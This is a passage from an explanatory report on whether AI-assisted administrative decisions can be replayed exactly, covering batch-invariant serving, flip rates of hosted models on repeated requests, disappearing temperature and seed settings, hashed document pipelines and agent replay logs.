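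| SGLang, deterministic mode | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

The test is stricter than a housing office needs, because two slightly different scores usually lead to the same token. But the differences can also change the answers. With vLLM's mode on, Suzuki lowered the number of prompt tokens the server reads in one step from 16,600 to 4,096. When requests ran one at a time, all 776 assessments stayed the same. When eight ran at once, the output changed on 114 assessments and the label on 6 in one run, and the output changed on 122 and the label on 8 in another. An office therefore has to store this setting with the others.

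Vosti, the server that Qin and colleagues built, uses kernels that do not depend on the current load and reuses cached results only if they come from exactly the same tokens. The program that manages requests has about 14,000 lines of code, with about 65,000 lines of computer-checked proof that neither scheduling nor caching changes a request's scores. The proof assumes that the software that translates the kernels for the GPU works correctly. In tests, Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

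It generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the ordinary modes of both programs. It also reads prompts more slowly than either program. For an office that sends long files and gets back one-line findings, most of the processing time would go to reading prompts.

### Cheaper ways to get the same answer

An office with its own server can avoid the batch problem by processing one request at a time. Gond and colleagues rule this out for large services because it wastes most of the GPU, but that may not matter to a housing office that reads 30 letters a day. The office would also have to replay the letters one at a time and turn off the reuse of cached prompts, because that reuse changed scores in tests by Qin and colleagues.

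Two systems from 2026 for busy servers keep the ordinary fast kernels. They rely on a weaker property that most of these kernels already have, which is that a request's result doesn't depend on its position in the batch as long as the batch size stays the same.

LLM-42, from Microsoft Research, generates text quickly and then checks it:

1. The server generates tokens in whatever batches are convenient.
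2. After a fixed number of tokens, such as 64, it computes them again in a pass that always has the same size, with dummy tokens to fill any gap.
3. It sends the user the tokens that match. At the first mismatch it keeps the token from the check, discards the rest, and continues from there.
4. It overwrites the cached results with those from the check, so that small errors do not carry over.

LLM-42 checks only the requests that need a repeatable answer, whereas in SGLang a single such request slows down every other request in its batch. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of them needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's speed fell to 415, while LLM-42 ran at 911.

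CoRun, from researchers at Nanjing University and Tencent, makes every batch the same size. It reads each prompt on its own, then generates text in batches of 256, filling empty places with dummy entries. It ties the random number sequence to the request instead of its place in the batch, so a seed gives the same random numbers even when requests move around. On three large models, CoRun processed 15% to 324% more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. With only one active request, nearly all the work goes into dummy entries, and CoRun was slower than vLLM's mode once the batch had more than 64 places.

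The evidence that CoRun gives identical answers is weaker than the evidence for its speed. Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts per model, alone and in a batch, and generated at most eight tokens for each. Two runs often agree for hundreds of tokens before they diverge, so matching text over eight tokens is weak evidence. The probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly, which is much stronger evidence.

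The two teams got different results for LLM-42. Gond and colleagues found that it recomputed at most 11% of tokens when every request needed a repeatable answer, and 0.32% on a common set of chatbot conversations. On the same type of conversations, Zhao and colleagues found that it threw away 18% of tokens with an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and 45% with a model that routes each token through a few of its many parts. In their tests, LLM-42 was also slower than vLLM's mode when all requests needed repeatable answers. The tests used different models and loads, and Gond and colleagues tested only one model, so neither result establishes how LLM-42 would perform with other models or loads.

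Estimates of how much batch invariance itself slows processing vary just as much. Suzuki found that processing took 18% longer. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% less text per second, and Zhao and colleagues found losses of up to 74% with vLLM's. Both teams were presenting a competitor to these modes, and their workloads differed from Suzuki's, whose model read about 30,000 tokens per request and wrote about 130. Suzuki's figure is probably the better guide for an office with long case files and short findings.

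A customer of a hosted model cannot turn on any of these systems and sees only that answers to the same request differ. Gond and colleagues suspect that overhead is why deterministic serving is mostly limited to debugging and verification. LLM-42 lets a user mark individual requests as needing a repeatable answer, so a provider could charge more for those requests.

### Changing the GPU or the number format

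Zhao et al. and Qin et al. promise identical output only on the same hardware and software. Libraries use different kernels on different GPU models, and matrix-multiplication circuits round differently from one GPU generation to the next, in ways NVIDIA does not document.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. At temperature 0 with 16-bit (BF16) numbers, over 90% of one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems differed in at least one set-up, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. On a set of 30 competition problems, the same model's accuracy with 16-bit numbers varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems, but it did not vary with 32-bit numbers. Models that reason at length before answering varied the most.

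Switching to 32-bit numbers doubles memory use and computing time. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit computing, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

More precision makes differences rarer but does not eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues found that the number of near-ties falls in proportion to the size of the error, so ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many changed tokens. In their tests on three GPU models, between 31% and 100% of BF16 answers differed between at least two of the models, compared with at most 0.51% of answers with LayerCast.

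They also wrote kernels that add numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the problem, and that use only arithmetic whose results an international standard specifies to the last bit. Across 12 tests, only one test problem still gave different outputs, because of an attention kernel they had not replaced. The new kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. If the kernels work as well on later GPUs, an office might not have to keep its old hardware running to replay old decisions, but Cooper and colleagues tested only three GPU models, all from NVIDIA.

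They also nearly mistook the effect of a changing date for a hardware effect. The software for one of their models, Llama 3.2, puts the current date into every prompt, so tests that ran past midnight sent different text for the same question. Until they used the same date in every run, this alone made the outputs for up to 37.6% of prompts appear to differ between GPUs. If the housing office's software does the same, a replay on 4 December will contain the wrong date unless the office has stored the full prompt the model received in March.

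## Experiments that send hosted models the same request repeatedly

Customers of a hosted model cannot control how the provider's servers run it, but they can send the same request many times and count how often the answer changes. The flip rate is the share of cases whose decision changes when the request is repeated. The housing office needs this rate to judge whether a new finding after a correction could be due to chance.

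### Fourteen deployments, seventy prompts, two days

In October 2026 Suzuki sent identical requests to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model was available through two routes, the provider's own programming interface (API) and a cloud platform. Suzuki calls each combination of model and route a deployment, so there were 14 deployments.

The 70 prompts, about blood glucose meters, were the same ones Suzuki used to test vLLM's batch-invariant mode. For each requirement, taken from US Food and Drug Administration guidance, the model returned a label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), a short reason, and quotations as evidence. The prompts ranged from 12,000 to about 500,000 characters. Suzuki sent each one five times on one day and five times on the next, one request at a time, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed wherever the interface accepted them. Suzuki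 left reasoning, the text that many newer models generate before answering, at the provider's default.

One requirement was a study with at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 returned "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. It quoted a precision study with ten meters when it answered "Satisfied", and a different study in the same document when it answered "Not satisfied".

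The table gives the first day's results. The three count columns show how many of the 70 prompts had at least one run out of five that differed from the others. The last column gives the chance that two runs of the same prompt have different labels, averaged over all prompts.

| Model | Route | Temperature 0 | Label changed | Cited passages changed | Any text changed | Two runs differ in label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
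| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini API | Ignored | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Agent Platform | Ignored | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini API | Ignored | 0 | 3 | 52 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google Agent Platform | Ignored | 1 | 3 | 61 | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude API | Accepted | 4 | 11 | 31 | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon Bedrock | Accepted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0% |
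| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude API | Rejected | 11 | 23 | 70 | 8.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Amazon Bedrock | Rejected | 10 | 28 | 70 | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude API | Rejected | 13 | 42 | 70 | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Amazon Bedrock | Rejected | 14 | 42 | 70 | 10.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI API | Rejected | 6 | 11 | 70 | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Azure OpenAI | Rejected | 10 | 15 | 70 | 7.7% |
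| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI API | Rejected | 14 | 20 | 70 | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Azure OpenAI | Rejected | 18 | 25 | 70 | 13.7% |

Twelve of the 14 deployments changed at least one label, ten of them within the first day and two only between the two days. Suzuki's own batch-invariant server returned the same text every time for every prompt, but none of the deployments did.

The last column gives the relevant figure for a single replay, because the office compares one December answer with one March answer. That figure is an average over prompts that varied widely. For Opus 5.5 through the Claude API, 59 prompts kept their label in all five runs, but on the other 11, two runs disagreed about half the time. An office with similar letters could safely replay most of them, but on the rest, a replay would disagree with the original answer about half the time. The office could only find out which letters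 were affected by repeating each request.

Across all deployments, a prompt's label changed on the first day in 101 cases, and in 81 of them at least one run had returned "Cannot determine" instead of a definite label. The housing office's model doesn't have that option, so its label for letters of this kind might flip between "hardship shown" and "hardship not shown", though nobody has tested this.

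### Evidence that changes under a stable label

In 12 of the 14 deployments, the cited passages changed on more prompts than the label did, and in the other two neither changed. With Haiku 5.5 through the Claude API, 57 prompts kept the same label in all five runs, but the model cited different passages on 30 of them. These counts understate the changes in cited passages, because Suzuki treated two quotations as the same passage if they overlapped by a single character. An office that requires the cited evidence to match as well as the finding should expect more failed replays than one that compares only the findings.

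Suzuki also tested two possible remedies. The first was turning reasoning down to the lowest documented setting, which eight deployments allowed. The number of prompts with a changed label rose in seven of them, including from 14 to 42 for GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's API. The second was sending much shorter prompts, with only the six passages most relevant to the requirement. Nine deployments still returned differing text on nearly every prompt, and only three returned identical text for every prompt when it was repeated within a day.

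### What five identical answers rule out

A deployment can have a zero in the table and still be unstable. Suppose each run of a prompt has a probability *p* of returning something other than the usual label. Five runs then all return the usual label with probability (1 − *p*)⁵. At *p* = 0.45 this is 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05, so a prompt that returns something else nearly half the time still gives the usual label in all five runs in about one test out of twenty. By the usual 95% standard, five identical runs therefore exclude only values of *p* above about 0.45.

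Ruling out smaller values of *p* takes many more runs. For one prompt, the office would need 59 identical answers to rule out 5% and 299 to rule out 1%. With prompts as long as Suzuki's and at October 2026 list prices, 59 runs cost about 12 dollars on Claude Opus 5.5 and 18 cents on GPT-6 Luna. Either is affordable for one disputed case, but 59 runs for each of 400 letters would cost nearly 5,000 dollars on Opus.

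The 70 prompts together support a stronger conclusion than any one of them. If no label changed on any of the 70, at most 4.2% of such prompts would change label in five runs, at the same 95% level. This bound is slightly optimistic because the prompts came from only 49 combinations of device and requirement, so they are not fully independent.

The number of runs also affects how consistent a result looks. The table below gives the chance that all runs agree for different values of *p*.

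| Chance that one run departs from the usual label | All agree in 5 runs | All agree in 10 runs | All agree in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 0.6% |

A model that departs from its usual answer in 1% of runs would look stable in a five-run study and very unstable in a hundred-run one. Differences in run count alone make published percentages hard to compare.

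### The same model through different routes

Suzuki found that Claude Haiku 4.5's output changed more often across repeated requests through the Claude API than through Amazon Bedrock, with the same model version and request settings. Through the Claude API, its text changed on 31 of 70 prompts, its cited passages on 11 and its label on 4. Through Amazon Bedrock, its text changed on 2 prompts, its cited passages on 1 and its label on none.

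The difference in text and passages is far too large to be chance, but the difference in labels might be. If both routes were equally unstable, four label changes would all occur on the same route one time in eight (2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125). So an office could say that Bedrock gave more repeatable records for this model in October 2026, but not yet that it gave more repeatable findings.

Suzuki detected no difference in labels between the routes for the other six models. Haiku 4.5 was also the only model that ran at temperature 0 and without reasoning. For most of the others, the text varied so much on both routes that a difference between the routes would be hard to see. The same-day comparison for the two OpenAI models is weaker still because it used only the 20 shortest prompts.

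Open-weight models show the effect too. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of how language models judge conflicting evidence, compares two routes to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b using the same prompts, the same cases and temperature 0. The routes returned the same verdict on 217 of 279 cases (78%). Each route answered only once per case, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation within a route. But that variation should push cases both ways about equally, and here 28 cases moved from a verdict for one side to "Conflicting", while 5 moved in the opposite direction. The routes therefore seem to differ in tendency, which would matter to an applicant if one leaned towards refusal.

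Request-routing services pass each request to one of many hosting companies through a single interface, so some customers do not know which company ran their request. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used one such service, OpenRouter, to classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each, with eight open-weight models and 33 hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences received the same label every time.

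Using a single host would help only partly, because for five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within single hosts. On the researchers' own hardware, the same task at temperature 0 was perfectly repeatable.

### Answers that changed overnight

Gemini 3.8 Flash looked like the most stable model on the first day. It gave the same label in all five runs of every prompt, through both Google's Gemini API and its Agent Platform. The five runs also agreed on every prompt on the second day, but the label had changed from the first day on one prompt through the Gemini API and two through the Agent Platform. The chance that two outputs differed anywhere in their text was 1% to 9% within a day and 18% to 52% across days.

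Random picks alone are a poor explanation, because even a prompt on which the model was evenly split would give five identical labels on one day and five of the other label on the next only about once in 500 times. Something on Google's side probably changed overnight while the model identifier stayed the same, but Suzuki measured from outside and does not identify a cause. The labels would have looked stable in a test on a single day.

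*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports a larger overnight difference. Researchers using hosted models as measuring instruments decided before collecting any data that answers to byte-for-byte identical requests sent a day apart had to agree 99% of the time. The answers agreed 78% of the time, even though every request arrived, every answer had the right format, and every recorded metadata field stayed constant. The housing office's log could therefore match in every detail on two days even if the model behaved differently. Differences over months depend on how long providers keep a model unchanged.

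Suzuki tested each deployment for only two days and sent all requests from one region on ordinary pay-as-you-go accounts. An office in another region, or one that pays for reserved capacity, might see different rates. Suzuki's employer sells a self-hosted alternative, so it gains from unflattering results for hosted models. The prompts and requests are simple enough for others to repeat, at a total cost of about 1,300 dollars, as long as the models remain available. Gemini 3.5 Flash is already gone. Google replaced it on 8 October, according to the company's list of API changes, and Suzuki left its measurements out of the results.

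### Why other studies report different rates

Rover, Siqueira and colleagues reported a much starker result in March 2026. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* covers 4,104 runs across eight models and five API providers at temperature 0. Models reached over an API reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models on local machines. These rates measure matching outputs, so they don't show that a hosted model changes its decision in almost four cases out of five.

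The figure compares whole texts, so outputs that differed by one word counted as different. The models had to summarise a scientific abstract in three sentences or extract five facts from it. The outputs nearly always meant the same thing, scoring above 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity. Suzuki's results fit this, since Opus 5.5 changed its text on all 70 prompts but its label on only 11. Suzuki also notes that the 22% is an average over only two models, the ones that Rover and colleagues ran on every task.

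How often outputs match also depends on the task and the model. Rover and colleagues found that extraction outputs matched 80% of the time with DeepSeek Chat, a Chinese hosted model, and 44% of the time with GPT-4. The lowest rates, between 1% and 10%, came from Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web before it answers. Its prompt may contain different web pages each time, so these rates don't isolate the effect of repeating a request.

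Even a local model's output sometimes varied. On one machine, a small Llama model gave varying summaries for two of ten abstracts, which the researchers attributed to the first run after the model starts. Their definition of a match is also unclear. A note defines the rate as the share of abstracts for which all five runs are identical, but one abstract has a rate of 0.644, when a single abstract could only score 0 or 1 under that rule. The figure would fit a count of matching pairs. If eight of ten runs give one summary and the other two give another, 28 + 1 = 29 of the 45 pairs match, which is 0.644. Counting pairs gives a higher rate than requiring every run to agree.

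In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models ten times on eight tasks, using settings meant to remove randomness. They used one measure for identical text and another for identical answers. No model was consistent on all tasks, and accuracy varied by up to 15% from one run to the next.

Flip rates are lower when the answer is a short verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests Jev, a model that returns a probability with each verdict, on grading chemistry answers. Over five passes, about 3% of the verdicts changed, all on items where Jev's average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. A second model, Luna, graded 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71 (87%).

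As a simple precaution, the housing office could therefore save the probability of "not shown" in the March record. It would then know in December whether the refusal had been a near-tie. Some services don't return probabilities, though. The one that *Cherry-pick Override* used for its main runs of gpt-oss-120b did not, so the paper needed the second route.

None of these experiments used grant applications, loan files or insurance claims. The closest is Suzuki's task, in which a model reads a long file, applies a written requirement and cites evidence. Its labels changed between two runs at rates of 0% to 14%. That range is a reasonable first guess for an office that has not measured its own rate, but it does not replace measuring it.

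### Temperature and seed settings are disappearing

Most of these studies requested temperature 0, a setting customers will soon be unable to use on many hosted models. Eight of Suzuki's 14 deployments rejected it: both OpenAI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each through two routes. The four Google deployments accepted the setting but ignored it. It took effect only for Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had promised to keep available only until 15 October 2026.

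A setting that the provider silently ignores can damage a decision record more than one it rejects. Google states that its API ignores temperature from Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite onward, and that later generations will return an error. The same applies on its cloud platform, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. An office that sends a temperature of 0 and logs the settings it sent would record 0 for a decision made at some other value. The guide *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells customers to remove the setting.

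Anthropic removed the temperature setting in API version 2026-10-21, which returns an error for any request that includes it, whatever the model. Every request must name an API version, and Anthropic's *API versions* explains that existing settings keep working within a version. Version 2023-06-01 allowed temperature, although Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 already rejected any value other than the default.

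This could have affected the housing office in November, while its snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still running. Rover and colleagues used that snapshot at a temperature of 0, so it accepted the setting. If the office had set a temperature of 0 in March, a replay would have needed the same setting and the old API version. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the software libraries it released on 21 October use the new version by default, so the office's replay would have returned an error after a routine library update. A programmer in a hurry would probably have deleted the temperature to get rid of the error, and so replayed the March decision at a different setting.

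Removing the option to set temperature to 0 does not necessarily make a model less stable. Gemini 3.8 Flash ignores the setting and changed no labels within a day, while Haiku 4.5 ran at 0 and changed four through the Claude API. A temperature of 0 also can't prevent variation caused by rounding on busy servers. But without the setting, customers lose the only control over randomness that they could record and reuse later.

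Setting a seed does not guarantee that a hosted model will repeat its output. Anthropic does not offer a seed setting. OpenAI introduced one in 2023, expecting outputs to mostly match if the seed, the other settings and the system fingerprint all matched. In Suzuki's test, both OpenAI models accepted a seed of 0, but their text still varied on all 70 prompts. Google's models also accepted a seed, and their text varied on 11 to 61 prompts. The seeds may have reduced the variation, but the test had no comparison without them.

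OpenAI may also be phasing out its seed parameter. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on the company's forum reports that the newer Responses interface has no seed and that the older interface marks the seed as deprecated. This is one customer's account, not an official announcement. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* recommends Responses for new projects, so if the user is right, new customers who follow that advice would start without a seed.

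Google advises customers who want more determinism to write explicit rules for their task into the model's instructions. This may help with findings. If the housing office defined hardship as, say, less than 900 euros a month after rent, more letters would have a clear answer instead of a near-tie. But adding rules doesn't make a past request repeatable, because it changes the prompt.

### A stable answer can be wrong

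The experiments without an answer key measure only whether a model gives the same answer each time. A program that returned "Cannot determine" for every prompt would have a flip rate of zero. Suzuki did not check which labels were correct, so the table does not rank the models by quality, and a deployment whose labels never changed may have been consistently wrong.

Taking the most common of several answers has the same limit. For the glucose meter requirement, a majority vote would have produced "Cannot determine", the answer in three of five runs. A majority vote is more likely than a single run to give the same label when repeated, but someone still has to read the documents to determine whether they meet the requirement.

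Atıl and colleagues could measure accuracy because their tasks had known answers. They compared a model's best possible score, which counts a question as right if any run got it right, with its worst possible score, which counts a question as wrong if any run got it wrong. The gap was as large as 70%. A hardship letter has no known correct answer, so if six runs return "not shown" and four return "shown", an office learns little more than that the case is borderline for that model.

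Repetition is still useful for deciding which letters a person should read first, but it will miss letters that the model misreads the same way every time. For example, if the model overlooks hardship whenever an applicant describes it indirectly or formally, it will return "hardship not shown" in all 59 runs.

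## Experiments that rerun whole document pipelines and agents

Experiments on repeated requests send a model the same finished prompt. In many systems, other programs build that prompt, and each can change what the model reads. Suppose the housing office's applicants sent folders of scanned papers instead of a single letter. Software would convert the scans to text, split the text into passages, pick the ones most relevant to hardship, and paste them into the prompt. A replay in December works only if each program returns the same result it did in March. Replaying an agent, a model that calls tools over many steps, is harder because its own replies determine which records it looks up.

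### A pipeline with a hash at every stage

In October 2026 Suzuki tested whether a whole document pipeline could repeat its work exactly. The pipeline ran open-weight models on a single GPU. It read 337 public FDA documents about blood glucose meters, 3,150 pages in all, and assessed 83 devices against guidance requirements, which made 776 assessments. It works in six steps:

1. Extraction copies the text stored in each PDF. If a page holds fewer than 200 characters of stored text, a text-recognition (OCR) model reads an image of the page instead. This happened on 100 pages.
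2. Chunking cuts the text into passages of at most 1,400 characters, which overlap by 120.
3. Embedding turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
4. Retrieval scores every passage in that device's documents against the requirement, by shared words and by similarity of vectors, and keeps the best six.
5. Judgment sends the six passages and the requirement to Gemma 4 31B, which returns a label, a reason and quotations.
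6. Checking looks for each quotation in the passage it cites and removes any that it can't find. If no quotation remains, the program changes the label to "Cannot determine".

The program stores a hash after each step. When two runs differ, the first hash that doesn't match shows where the difference began.

Suzuki ran the pipeline once as a reference, then repeated it under conditions that should not change the results. These included stopping it halfway and resuming, feeding it documents in reverse order or sixteen at a time, adding a document and deleting it again, moving to another machine with the same GPU model, and waiting a day. Every hash matched across the 337 documents and 776 assessments. Labels differed between devices for 19 of the 20 questions that the pipeline applied to more than one device, so the hashes did not match merely because every device got the same label.

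The results for a second set of 85 documents, on infusion pumps, also matched in four runs. This is weaker evidence about judgments because the pipeline returned "Cannot determine" in 422 of 516 cases. Eight answers that the program could not read were identical in all four runs, so exact repetition reproduces failures too.

Judging all 776 cases took 20 minutes and about 76 cents of GPU time. If the prompts for the 400 letters from the faulty import were of similar length, running each one with the wrong income and again with the right one would cost about 80 cents.

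Comparing the hashes can sometimes settle a complaint without running the model. Suppose an applicant replaces a misread payslip, and the office reruns the first four steps with the corrected text. If the same six passages rank highest, and neither the payslip nor its figures appear in them, the prompt is identical to the one in March, so the error can't have affected the model's finding. This works even if the provider has since retired the hosted model, as long as the office can still run its own extraction and search.

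### Search results that depend on how the index was built

Batch invariance keeps other requests from affecting a result. Suzuki removed it from one step at a time to find out which steps needed it. With sixteen documents in progress at once, the OCR text changed in 13 of 42 documents with scanned pages, while documents with stored text were unaffected. Embedding was far more sensitive. The vectors differed from those of a run made alone in at least 332 of the 337 documents, and the vectors from two busy runs matched in only 3.

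Comparing a question with every passage in a large collection is slow, so most search software builds an index that finds probable best matches by searching only part of the collection. Suzuki built several indexes from the same passages and vectors and counted how many of 33 questions returned the same six passages, in the same order, as they did with the first index of that kind.

| Change | hnswlib, an approximate search library | Elasticsearch, vector search | Elasticsearch, keyword search | Suzuki's exact search |
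|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt in the same order | 33 | 30 | 33 | 33 |
| Rebuilt in reverse order | 5 | 26 | 33 | 33 |
| Several passages added at once | 24–29 | 27–30 | 33 | 33 |
| Document added, then deleted | 33 | 30 | 32 | 33 |
| Index split into three parts | not tested | 27 | 3 | 33 |

The keyword results arise because keyword search gives rare words more weight than common ones, which makes a passage's score depend on the whole collection. Elasticsearch keeps counting deleted documents until it clears them out. After Suzuki added and deleted one document, the scores changed for all 33 questions, but the top six results changed for only one.

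hnswlib became repeatable when Suzuki made it search more thoroughly, and it then returned the same passages as an exact search. Exact search was practical here because the collection had only 4,977 passages and each search covered a single device. An office with a very large archive might have to use an approximate index. It should then keep the index file itself, because rebuilding it from the same documents may not give the same results.

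*On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that approximate search can return identical results on every run. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding retrieved passages to a prompt. This finding is compatible with Suzuki's because Wang and colleagues fixed the random seeds and the number of threads, while Suzuki deliberately varied how the indexes were built.

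Wang and colleagues also measured how search results change when a collection grows. They indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries, and recorded the top 50 results for each. After they added 1,980 documents, about 80% of the earlier results were still in the top 50. With one of the three index types, the share ranged from 64% to 92% across queries. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection, so we would expect a 20% loss if they were as relevant as the old ones.

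The remaining results kept their order, as expected in vector search, where the similarity between a query and an old document doesn't depend on which other documents are present. A replay therefore has to search the March collection, which the office can restore if it records when it added and removed each passage.

Replacing the embedding model changes search results more. Wang and colleagues compared three embedding models on the same 5,000 documents, using exact search, and any two of them shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. A provider may also host the embedding model and later retire it. If the office stored every vector, including the one for the question, it could repeat a March search after losing the model. But if a correction changed the question or a passage, the office would need the old model to make a vector for the new text.

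### The same software on another GPU

Suzuki's reference machine had an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU. Running the same software and settings on an NVIDIA H100 changed results at almost every stage.

| Stage | Matched the reference run |
|---|---|
| Documents with stored text | 294 of 294 |
| Documents with scanned pages | 33 of 43 |
| Vectors, by document | 0 of 337 |
| Six retrieved passages | 650 of 776 |
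| Full output of the judgment model | 117 of 776 |
| Final label | 742 of 776 |

Most of the 34 label changes arose after the retrieval step. The label changed in 30 of the 650 cases whose prompts were identical (4.6%) and in four of the 126 cases whose passages differed (3.2%).

The checking rule also accounted for 11 of the 34 cases. In these, the model returned the same label on both GPUs, but its quotations failed the check in one of the runs, so the program downgraded the label. Overall, 21 labels moved from "Satisfied" to "Cannot determine" and 7 moved the other way, so the errors might not cancel out if the housing office changed its hardware.

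A second H100 machine, eleven days later, reproduced the first H100 run exactly. So each GPU model gives stable results, but the two models disagree on about 4% of labels. On 400 letters, the hardware alone would change about 18 findings. The office needn't keep its own machine for years, since it could rent one with the same GPU model for as long as someone offers it. Suzuki set up the second H100 machine from a disk image, a complete copy of the reference machine's software, which is convenient to archive. Other hardware may not work at all. An A100, an earlier NVIDIA GPU, could not run this configuration.

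A scheduling setting caused a worse kind of difference. In the earlier tests of vLLM, lowering the limit on how many prompt tokens the server reads in one step changed outputs when eight requests ran at once. Two runs at the lower limit also differed from each other, on 143 of 776 outputs. When several long prompts share a small limit, how the server splits each one depends on which others are waiting, and the batch-invariant mode doesn't make outputs independent of the split. An office that used the low limit on a busy server in March could restore the setting in December and still fail to reproduce its decisions, so it would have needed to discover the problem before making the first one.

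### A configuration manifest

Suzuki calls the stored list of everything in the configuration a manifest. The table lists the entries that an office running its own pipeline would need, based on these tests, and the effect of changing each entry where Suzuki measured it.

| Part of the system | What the manifest names | Measured effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Program version, rule for using OCR, image resolution, OCR model and its settings | Text of 13 of 42 scanned documents, without batch invariance |
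| Passages | Maximum length, overlap, rule for where to cut | Not tested |
| Embedding | Model, number format, whether texts run singly or in batches, any instruction added to the question | Vectors of at least 332 of 337 documents |
| Search | Documents in scope, exact or approximate method, index settings, weights, rule for ties, number of passages kept | Top six for up to 30 of 33 questions |
| Prompt | Template, permitted labels, required answer format | Not tested |
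| Judgment model | Exact weights and number format | Not tested in the pipeline |
| Serving software | Version, batch-invariant mode, attention kernel, tokens per step, requests at once, answer limit | Up to 167 of 776 outputs, for tokens per step |
| Hardware | GPU model, driver, version of NVIDIA's CUDA software | 659 of 776 outputs and 34 labels |
| Steps after the model | Quotation check, treatment of unreadable answers | The check set 32 labels in the reference run |
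| The office's own code | Exact version of the source code | Not tested |

The last row is an addition. Suzuki's manifests list each component's models, libraries and parameters but not the pipeline's source code. Suzuki corrected the extraction program during the study, which a manifest without a code version would not have recorded. The output hashes would reveal the correction only if the new program produced different text.

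An office that uses a hosted model can fill in the rows for its own programs, but it has only an identifier for the weights and knows nothing useful about the serving software and hardware. It should record the route, the date and any identifiers the provider returns, although it can't restore the system from them.

Nobody outside Suzuki's company has reproduced the pipeline results, and the code is proprietary. Suzuki plans to release a minimal version of it with a script for checking the hashes. Until someone runs that version, the results for individual stages are easier to trust, because they agree with other work on serving software and search.

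### Agents that reach the same decision by different routes

In the pipeline, a fixed program selects what the model reads, whereas an agent chooses what to look up. Given a housing application, the agent might look up the applicant's income, then the rent, then earlier grants, and stop when it has enough information. A replay can therefore make different lookups and still return the same decision.

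Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two invented financial tasks, each with 50 cases. In one task the agent investigated faulty data and decided whether to repair it, quarantine it or pass it to a person. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but it called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In the other task, on suspicious payments, an OpenAI open-weight model repeated its sequence of tools more often (92% of cases) than its decision (86%).

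One faulty record contained a negative trade price. Sonnet chose quarantine in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a person only in the first. If a housing agent behaved this way, it would alert an official to a refusal in one run but not when it made the same refusal in the next. An office that compares only decisions would count this as a successful replay.

Khatchadourian acknowledges gaps in the records behind these figures. The test program rewrote the logs of cases whose decisions changed, leaving empty lists where the tools' answers should have been, so evidence was lost for the cases that most needed explaining. One model, Granite, scored 100% for repeating its sequence of tools because it never called any. The current version of the study also drops a correlation reported in earlier versions. Seyedkazemi Ardebili still cites the study for the finding that repeatability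 and accuracy were not detectably related, but that citation is no longer reliable.

*DFAH-Bench* (2026), a follow-up by Khatchadourian, treats whether the record is complete as a separate question from whether reruns agree. Two logs can match perfectly even if both omit the same action.

### Logs that store replies under a hash of the request

*The Log is the Agent* describes a program that replays an agent's run from stored replies. The program records every step as an event, as in event sourcing, and stores each model reply under a hash of the whole request, which includes the instructions, messages, model identifier, available tools, and required answer format. For a tool call, the hash covers the tool's name and the values the agent sent. During a replay, the program rebuilds each request, computes its hash, and looks for a reply stored under that hash.

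If there is no match, the default permissive mode sends the request to the model and records the new reply. The strict mode stops at the first event that differs from the log. Even a different date in the prompt would cause a mismatch, so the program takes times from the log instead of the computer's clock.

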